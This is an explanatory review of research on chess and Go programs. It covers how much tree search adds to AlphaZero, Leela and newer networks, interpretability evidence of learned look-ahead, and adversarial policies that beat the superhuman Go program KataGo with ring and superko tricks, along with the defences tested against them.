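### What a small search adds

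Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela played with and without search. They set the tournament's rating scale by fixing their largest network at 2,299, its rating against bots.

| Program | How it chose moves | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value network only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
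| AlphaZero | Search with 400 visits | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy network only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value network only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Search with 400 visits | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| ChessBench network (270 million weights) | Predicted value of each move | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 0.05 seconds on each legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds on the position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

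Only the policy rows come from a single pass of the network over the current position. In value-only play, the program evaluates the position after each legal move and compares the results. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this amounts to a one-ply search. Value-only play rated higher than policy-only play by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, although part of that difference may come from how well each network learned its task.

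A search of 400 visits added another 478 Elo points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, and a 440-point lead means an expected score of 93 percent. AlphaZero made 400 visits in about five milliseconds in its matches with Stockfish, so these figures understate how much search adds in serious play. AlphaGo Zero's far larger gain from search in Go also suggests this.

The two Stockfish rows show the value of choosing where to search. Both versions used about 1.5 seconds a turn in positions with the usual 30 or so legal moves. The first had to divide that time equally among the moves, while the second could spend more of it on the moves that looked best and was 224 points stronger.

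Replacing search with a larger network also used computing time inefficiently. On the same type of chip, the ChessBench network averaged 57 milliseconds per move, while Leela took 116 milliseconds with 400 visits and was 559 points stronger. Ruoss and colleagues were not aiming for efficiency, and they say their networks would do poorly in computer tournaments that limit computation.

### Search moved into training

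An obvious objection is that these networks still depend on an enormous amount of search, done during training instead of during the game. Ruoss and colleagues used a Stockfish search to produce each of their 15.3 billion labels, and the AlphaZero and Leela policy networks learned to imitate the results of MCTS.

This correctly describes where the skill came from, and it fits Ruoss and colleagues' stated aim of finding out how closely a network could approximate Stockfish's search. But the network had to apply what it learned to positions that nobody had searched for it, so it stored something more general than a list of results. It lost a good deal of Stockfish's strength in the process. Its rating was 412 points below that of the version that labelled its data, and Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close the gap.

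A stronger test is whether a network can improve without search in training. Miłosz and colleagues trained a recent Leela network further on games in which it chose every move from a single run of the policy network. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. They had tried many versions, so this small gain may be partly luck.

In a set of 100,000 puzzles, the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions, and one of the retrained versions got 1,595 of these right. In most of those 1,595, the original had come close to choosing the correct move. The retrained version found none of the 390 correct moves to which the original had given a probability below 5 percent, and none of the 186 that the original had ranked sixth or lower.

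The same thing happens in AlphaZero's search when a move gets no visits because its probability is low. Training without search mostly reordered moves that the search-trained network already rated highly. The run lasted only 2,000 training steps, so it does not rule out larger gains from longer training or from training a network from scratch.

### Stronger networks in 2025 and 2026

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the network that Miłosz and colleagues started from. The ChessBench network receives the board as a line of text, which puts opposite corners far apart even though a bishop can go from one to the other in one move. Chessformer instead learns which squares are related and adjusts those relationships to the position.

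Chessformer reached a rating of 2,374 with its policy alone and 2,466 with value-only play, on a scale that again puts the ChessBench network at 2,299. These are the best ratings in the recent work for chess without a tree search, but 2,466 is still almost 400 points below the older Leela network with 400 visits. That comparison is rough because the two ratings come from different tournaments. Chessformer's policy uses about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the ChessBench network.

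Chessformer also depends on earlier search. It learned from games in which another Leela network examined 600 positions before each move. In early experiments, the design of that network made almost no difference, and Monroe and colleagues concluded that the strength of the search-assisted player mattered far more. Chessformer in turn made search more effective, adding more than 100 Elo points to the full Leela program when it replaced an older network.

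Ye and colleagues tried to build look-ahead into the network. Their program, DiffuSearch, predicts a short sequence of future moves and positions along with its next move, and revises the whole prediction over 20 rounds. In their own tournament, it was rated 1,995, compared with 1,467 for a network of about the same size that predicted only the next move. DiffuSearch needed to predict the future positions as well as the moves, because when it predicted future moves alone, it chose Stockfish's move less often than the simpler network did.

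Adding MCTS with 100 visits to the simpler network raised its rating by only 2 points, to 1,469. The value network guiding that search was weak, with a rating of 1,078 on its own. Search added hundreds of points to Leela and AlphaZero because their value networks were much better.

Without search, these networks become less reliable as the solution gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer policy on forced mates, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the mate.

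| Length of forced mate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, which explains some of the decline. But search handles these problems well, as Simon's MATER showed.

Puzzle results are also a poor guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its rating fell by 258 points. Most positions in a game have no winning combination, and a network trained only on positions that have one learns little about the rest.

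### Looking ahead inside the network

A network can play without a search program and still look ahead internally. A transformer processes a position in successive layers, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of look-ahead in a 15-layer Leela policy network, which keeps separate internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

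The two main techniques were probing and activation patching. Probing means training a small, simple model to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. Activation patching means replacing some of the activations with those from a slightly different position, to see whether the network's output depends on them.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 on Lichess, that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives mate on h4, two plies after the knight move. If Leela looks ahead, the information it stores for the h4 square should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

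For the patching experiment, the researchers made small changes to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched one square at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that move's probability.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third ply would end lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching each puzzle's most influential square among those not directly involved lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would cut 50 percent to 37 percent.

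Jenner and colleagues also found that one of the network's attention heads, which pass information between squares, often carries information from the square of the third ply back to the square of the first. Setting one of this head's connections to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 cuts a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent.

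A probe correctly predicted the destination square of the third ply in 92 percent of the puzzles, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The probe result alone would show only that the network contains this information, but the patching results show that the network also uses it.

The evidence comes from difficult puzzles that Leela had solved, so it does not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. It also covers only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas a search compares several.

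*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines and to positions with two promising lines. Probes could still detect the destination square of the seventh ply, the player's fourth move, but with low accuracy. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela rated two good first moves almost equally. Disrupting the square of the third ply in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compares the two lines.

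Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. For each of the network's top two moves, they identified the 100 internal features that affected it most. The two sets overlapped by only about 7 percent on average, which suggests that the network processes different moves in parallel.

These results suggest that the networks do more than judge positions by their present appearance. They do not show that the networks run anything like MCTS, which can keep extending a promising line for as long as time allows, whereas a 15-layer network has to stop after 15 layers. Cruz also cautions that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

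### When the network overrides a winning line

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave a more cautious pawn capture 35.8 percent. When they removed a White pawn irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7 percent. They traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defence.

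Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that such cases are common in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle or late layer ranked the right move first, but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles".

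They selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. The results were similar to those for solved puzzles but somewhat weaker. A probe could identify the third ply of the winning line in up to 79 percent of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent of the solved ones. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 percent the network played a quiet move instead.

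Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. To test the idea, they adjusted the activations in the second-to-last layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved.

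With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The adjustment may therefore work partly by making the network more likely to choose risky moves in general, which helps in puzzles because they so often require a sacrifice. In whole games, the last layer helps far more than it hurts, raising the network's rating from 1,670 to 2,268. Preferring safe moves is a good heuristic in most positions, but it fails in some of the rare ones where the winning move looks reckless.

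Even a little search would correct many of these errors. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so comparing the two moves one ply ahead would have favoured the correct one. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, an average of 93 percent of the visits went to the correct move. In normal play, Leela also solves the forgotten puzzles if it searches long enough, but it needs more visits than it would with the policy from one layer earlier, because the last layer lowers the correct move's probability.

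## KataGo: how a superhuman Go program can be made to lose

A little search would correct many of the errors in the forgotten chess puzzles, but search helps much less when the policy and value networks make the same mistake. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a mistake in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent that beginners at Go can beat, but that won 72 percent of its games against KataGo even when KataGo made 10 million visits before every move.

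### How KataGo differs from AlphaZero

KataGo is an open-source program by David Wu. Like AlphaZero, it learns from self-play and uses a policy, a value and MCTS. In an edited podcast interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explained that DeepMind had deliberately kept AlphaZero simple, which left many easy improvements for others to make.

Some layers of KataGo's network can summarise the whole board, while each layer of AlphaZero's combines information only from nearby points. KataGo also learns to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game, which speeds up training. Some of its inputs are hand-coded facts, such as which stones a ladder would capture. Wu (2019) reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that a week of training on several dozen GPUs produced a program about as strong as a top professional, or slightly stronger.

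The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had far more training, equivalent to at least 15,881 days on a single GPU. They estimated that it played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it used more than 128 visits a move. Researchers still use KataGo to analyse games, as in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026).

### The rules that matter here

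Go players take turns placing stones on the points of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty and then removes its stones.

An eye is an empty space that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, or "alive", because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group without two eyes can still survive by capturing the stones around it first, and the side with more liberties usually wins that race.

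A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. In the experiments, each player scored one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection in areas bordered only by their stones. White received 6.5 extra points for moving second.

Human players usually agree at the end of the game which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules remove a stone only if it lies inside an area that would stay safe for the opponent even if the opponent never played there again. Any other doomed stone stays on the board and can prevent the territory around it from counting for the opponent.

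### Training against a frozen opponent

An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one particular opponent, the victim, by exploiting its mistakes. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They trained it much like AlphaZero, with three changes.

The adversary trains through victim-play instead of self-play, playing against a copy of KataGo that never changes. The adversary learns only from its own turns because it is meant to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

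The attack also uses a modified tree search. AlphaZero's search uses its own network to predict both players' moves, so an adversary that searched this way would model KataGo as avoiding any trap the adversary would avoid. Instead, at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, the adversary's search samples a move from KataGo's policy network, which models KataGo as playing without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of those turns, but if the adversary makes 600 visits and KataGo makes 4,096, this takes about 2.5 million visits a move.

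The third change was a curriculum. An adversary with random starting weights loses almost every game against the finished KataGo, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

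The adversary secures one corner and leaves doomed stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo then passes, as if it had already won. The adversary passes too, which ends the game with the doomed stones still on the board. KataGo gets no points for any empty area that touches those stones.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last stone in each game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

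KataGo made a real mistake in the game it was playing, despite the objection that it would have won these games under human rules. It had trained under the computer rules, and Wang and colleagues had turned off its optional settings for playing in a more human way.

Search easily corrected the mistake, however. When KataGo made just 8 visits a move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent. Two passes end the game, so a search that tries them gets the exact result from the rules instead of an estimate from the network.

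Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had nothing left to play outside its own permanently safe territory. The patched version won all 1,000 of its games against the pass adversary. It was almost as strong as the original in normal play, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits per move.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers repeated the training against the patched version. By the end of the new curriculum, KataGo was using 131,072 visits per move, so the games took a lot of computation to play. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

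The resulting cyclic adversary won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. Wang and colleagues also tested it against the unpatched KataGo to check that it wasn't exploiting a side effect of the patch. The adversary used 600 search visits per move in every match.

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
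| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. Even 58 percent would be remarkable, since KataGo made more than 16,000 visits for each one the adversary made. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

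### One game from start to finish

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary's opening moves were poor, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10.

At move 20, the adversary started to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary stayed near the edges, which left the centre to KataGo. KataGo surrounded the small group with a connected ring of stones.

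From move 74, the adversary used its apparently dead stones to help build a second wall around the outside of KataGo's ring, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 it could no longer save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

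In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99 percent until shortly before the end. The estimate often drops sharply one move before the adversary captures the ring, long after the last chance to save it. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly.

The adversary also makes serious mistakes. In four of its ten losses that the expert examined, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but failed to. In the other six, KataGo broke through the outer wall, usually with moves that would have made sense even if the ring had been safe. KataGo's wins are therefore weak evidence that it detected the danger.

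### Why the network misjudges a ring

Wu gave his fullest explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a forum post about the attack. Most of the layers in KataGo's network pass information only between neighbouring points, so information about a distant liberty has to go through many layers. Wu compared this to a game of telephone. A stone that receives a count of three liberties from the east and touches one more passes a count of four to the west.

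This works for ordinary groups because the counts stop at the ends of the group. A ring has no ends, so a count can go around it more than once. If the ring has four liberties, two laps give a count of eight and three give twelve.

Miscounting eyes may be an even bigger problem. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the program Leela Zero, Wu pointed out that groups with two eyes almost always survive in the training games, whatever surrounds them. If the network counts a ring's only eye twice, the ring looks permanently safe. This would explain why KataGo's confidence stays so high while the adversary surrounds the ring.

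Training does little to push the network toward a better method. Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so the faulty count works in more than 99.9 percent of games. Self-play doesn't expose the error either, because both sides make it.

Several findings support this account:

- Wu edited positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the misjudgement disappeared.
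- Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which changing one stone completed or broke a ring but hardly affected the true state of the game. The network's activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of them differed sharply in layer 26.
- The same activations changed when Wu later trained KataGo on ring positions.

Wu was more than 70 percent confident in the general explanation, but in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* he stressed that it was "not proven". *Vision transformer*, a page on the attack's project website, reports a later experiment in which a Go program built on a transformer was also vulnerable. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so the passing of counts between neighbours, which is part of Wu's explanation, can't be the whole cause. The rarity of rings in self-play is a problem for either type of network.

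People can also misjudge rings at first. But in the podcast interview that Go Magic published, Wu said people usually understand the idea after a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

### Why more search helps so little

MCTS averages many evaluations, which reduces error when some are too high and others too low. But until the capture, almost every position in the search tree contains the same ring. The value network therefore overrates KataGo's chances in all of them, and averaging 10 million such estimates doesn't correct the error.

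The search can correct the estimate only by following a line of play until the ring is captured. The policy makes this unlikely, because moves that attack or defend a safe group look pointless. When every move seems to lead to the same result, the visit-share formula in the AlphaZero section gives each move visits in proportion to its probability. If the capture takes four attacking moves and the policy gives each a probability of 1 percent, only about one visit in 100 million will follow the whole line.

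More search helps in many real positions. The team's Go expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move. Each was KataGo's last chance to win. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
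| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These positions came from an earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits a move. The finished adversary set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games.

Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move, and gave it a billion visits in each. It chose a losing move every time. Because they picked positions from games KataGo had already lost, the test is weak evidence of how often this happens. But a billion visits would take more than four days on the hardware mentioned above, so a player could not fix these errors just by waiting longer.

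### Beginners can beat the adversary

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both the pass adversary and the cyclic adversary. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It chose its moves as if its human opponents would play like KataGo, and it may have lost some games as a result, but the researchers doubted that a better model of them would have helped much.

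An Elo rating can't describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo easily beats novices, and those novices beat the adversary. The adversary's 97.3 percent score against KataGo would, taken alone, put it about 620 points above KataGo.

A very weak early version of KataGo also resisted the finished attack better than the strongest version did. The team's expert suggested that the early version plays many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and sometimes saves its ring by accident.

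### Attacks by people and on other programs

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program run by someone outside the team, which was the strongest program on KGS at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

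Pelrine built a small group for the program to surround, then enclosed the resulting ring and captured it before the program defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The forum post Wu commented on, later retitled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, describes how a program in this situation tends to play slack moves elsewhere instead of fighting to save the ring.

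The computer adversary did much worse against other programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo. It had never trained against either program, and its search used KataGo's network to predict their replies. It still won more often than the best human players, who almost never beat these programs.

Those win rates understate how widespread the underlying error is. In about 2020 or 2021, before anyone knew that an opponent could reliably create such positions, Wu had found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. Others have since used the ring attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. Wu has added ring positions to KataGo's training, but Wang and colleagues beat a retrained version by training their adversary further.

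Finbarr Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar attack in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). If one player's strategy never changes, the game becomes a single-player problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best response to that strategy. A strategy's exploitability is the amount by which the best response to it improves on the result of perfect play by both sides. Any successful adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better adversary may exist.

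Their adversary won 90 percent of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the replica at 800 visits was between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman in strength. Their own result against KataGo at 10 million visits is therefore much stronger evidence that a clearly superhuman program can have such a weakness.

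### Is KataGo still superhuman?

Some readers of the forum post objected that people were beating KataGo with a strategy that a computer had found using a great deal of computation. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that a win counts however the player learned the winning idea. The difficulty of finding the strategy helps explain why nobody is known to have exploited the weakness in KataGo's first three years, even though professionals used it widely. But Pelrine played his games without a computer's help, so KataGo is superior only to people who don't know the attack.

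KataGo is far from a perfect player. White's 6.5 extra points make a draw impossible, so one colour can always force a win. A perfect player that alternated colours would therefore win at least half its games against any opponent. With 4,096 visits per move, the unpatched KataGo won 27 of 1,000 games against an adversary that novices can beat.

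## KataGo's defences: why the weakness has been hard to remove

David Wu began training KataGo against the ring attack in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested his defence and two of their own. One used repeated rounds of attack and defence, and the other used a different kind of neural network. The original cyclic adversary won few or no games against any of the three, but newly trained adversaries beat them all.

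Go looked like a good game for building a program with no such weakness. KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. Even a novice can learn to counter the attack by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

Tseng and colleagues trained their adversaries with the same method as Wang and colleagues. They usually started from an adversary that could already build rings, which saved a lot of training.

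### Training on ring positions

Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. He later added other kinds of ring that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Two months after the change, he reported in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* that the network's evaluations of many ring positions had shifted dramatically and were still improving.

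After a year of this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained a later version of that adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days. The retrained adversary won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits a move, and 27 percent at 65,536.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent. But Tseng and colleagues produced another adversary with 293 GPU-days of further training, less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. This adversary won 75 percent of its games against that network at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536.

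This adversary built larger, more elongated rings. At 65,536 visits, it also won 35 percent of its games against the December network, more than the adversary that had trained against that network. The December network was therefore already weak to large rings, and five more months of training had not removed the weakness.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo by hand before, learned the large-ring attack from game records. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The earlier attack on that network was harder to copy, and he needed more than 20 attempts to win with it, even at only 512 visits.

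### The gift attack

One adversary exploited a weakness that did not involve rings. Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to build rings, hoping that it would explore more widely. The new adversary won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although that network plays at a superhuman level with only 64. Training the adversary took 6 percent as much computation as training the network.

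The attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones by placing one, a gift with no benefit to KataGo. KataGo then needs to capture the adversary's new stone, but the rule forbids this because it would restore the board to its state before the gift. The adversary has arranged its stones so that KataGo's inability to recapture brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life.

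One of the network's inputs marks moves that the superko rule forbids. But when Wu examined these positions, the network's predictions did not change with the version of the rule in force. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the experiments, he suggested that the network had overgeneralised. The same shape appears fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift is harmless. The exact superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions.

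Both the policy and the value network miss the danger, but search can find it because it is only two or three moves away. The adversary's win rate fell steeply beyond about 1,000 visits. After Wu added the adversary's positions to the training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

Pelrine could reproduce the gift attack when KataGo used one visit per move, but not when it used 256 or 512. He had to make the gift attractive enough for KataGo to play it, without drawing so much search to that part of the board that it found the moves that followed. The ring attack doesn't have this conflict, because it works better the less KataGo searches near the ring.

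### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on someone first finding the dangerous positions. Tseng and colleagues automated this step by alternately training KataGo and an adversary, starting from the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its normal strength. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

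Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It usually still beat the older adversaries too. But it rarely reached 100 percent, even though the adversary's play was otherwise weak.

After the ninth round of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary once more as a test. It won 59 percent of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

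Every adversary in the series built rings, which varied in size, position and the shape of the group inside. In the last version, that group was a small diamond. A person who knew how to beat one adversary could almost certainly beat them all, but what KataGo learned from one variation did not transfer smoothly to the next.

The researchers also trained a new adversary from the early version that did not build rings, without letting it play against the intermediate versions of KataGo. Training it took 5 percent of the computation used for the final KataGo and its nine rounds of defence. It won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

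This adversary leads KataGo to build a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two points. It is normally secure, because if the opponent plays one of the points, the owner can connect by playing the other. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many loose stones the adversary had left around it.

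KataGo's fatal mistake comes one move before the capture, which probably explains why eight times as much search helped it so much. Searching more than KataGo was not the only reason the adversary won, since it still won 13 percent of its games against KataGo at 512 visits when it did no search itself. More search also helped KataGo against another adversary, which began its games by passing several times. That adversary won 91 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits and 5 percent when it used 4,096.

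The 42 percent result at 65,536 visits shows that KataGo was still vulnerable at high visit counts, even though both adversaries stopped improving during training. Training an adversary is unpredictable, and one that stops improving may have settled on a poor version of the attack.

The defence also weakened KataGo's normal play. The final version was about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, though still clearly superhuman.

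### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu suggested that KataGo miscounts a ring's liberties because its network is convolutional, so most of its layers pass information only between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two patches and lets each patch use information from any other within a single layer.

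The transformer trained from scratch through self-play for 563 GPU-days. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network but reached the level of the best human professionals at about 32,000 visits a move. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed this opening, until Wu corrected the problem by adding positions by hand.

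An adversary with further training won 78 percent of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 percent at 512 visits. Even on an 11×11 board, a ring led the transformer, at 512 visits, to give White an 80 percent chance of winning a position that was won for Black. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate of White's chances fell to 1.7 percent.

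The weakness can therefore occur without convolution. The researchers also doubted that having only 16 layers explained the transformer's vulnerability, because it remained highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, where there is less distance to cover. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

The experiment does not show whether a transformer would learn about rings from suitable examples, since its training did not include Wu's hand-made positions. A mixed design may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that transformer designs taken directly from computer vision did not improve an AlphaZero program, so it combined transformer layers with convolutional ones. Tseng and colleagues describe the combined network as stronger than a convolutional one of similar size and less vulnerable on a set of ring positions,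 but still not safe.

### Is self-play to blame?

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits gains little from exploring unusual positions. It can learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

Wu's account in *Beyond the Board* is similar. Rings vary in size and number of liberties, in whether they contain an eye or another ring, and in whether the group inside is alive. These features combine to produce an enormous number of different fights. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play explores them reasonably well. Rings are rare, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough.

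The transformer experiment does not test this explanation directly, because both types of network learned through self-play. A lack of examples cannot be the whole problem either, because the nine-round version of KataGo had rings in nearly a fifth of its new training games and still failed against slightly different ones. A human beginner needs only a few examples, so the way these networks generalise must also matter.

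Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed to approach perfect play, such as the one used in DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. They did not test either approach in Go.

### Three measures of robustness

A program could be robust, meaning reliable even in the worst case, in several senses. Tseng and colleagues define three.

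Human robustness compares the program with a person of ordinary skill. In this thought experiment, an observer who knows exactly where the program will go wrong asks the person to play some of its moves. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. Requiring intention excludes beginners who accidentally save a ring by making needless captures.

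Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of its games without using more computation per move than the victim. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since someone may find an attack that takes less computation to train. Tseng and colleagues also express this robustness as a fraction of the computation used to train the victim. At a win rate of 50 percent, the fraction can't exceed 1, because an attacker could repeat the victim's training and get an equal player.

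Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results improve when it searches more, compared with how quickly they improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

| Defence | Could an amateur avoid the mistake? | Adversary's training, relative to the victim's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions (May 2024 network) | Yes | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
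| Nine rounds, against the last adversary | Yes | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against the bamboo-joint adversary | Yes | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Yes | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

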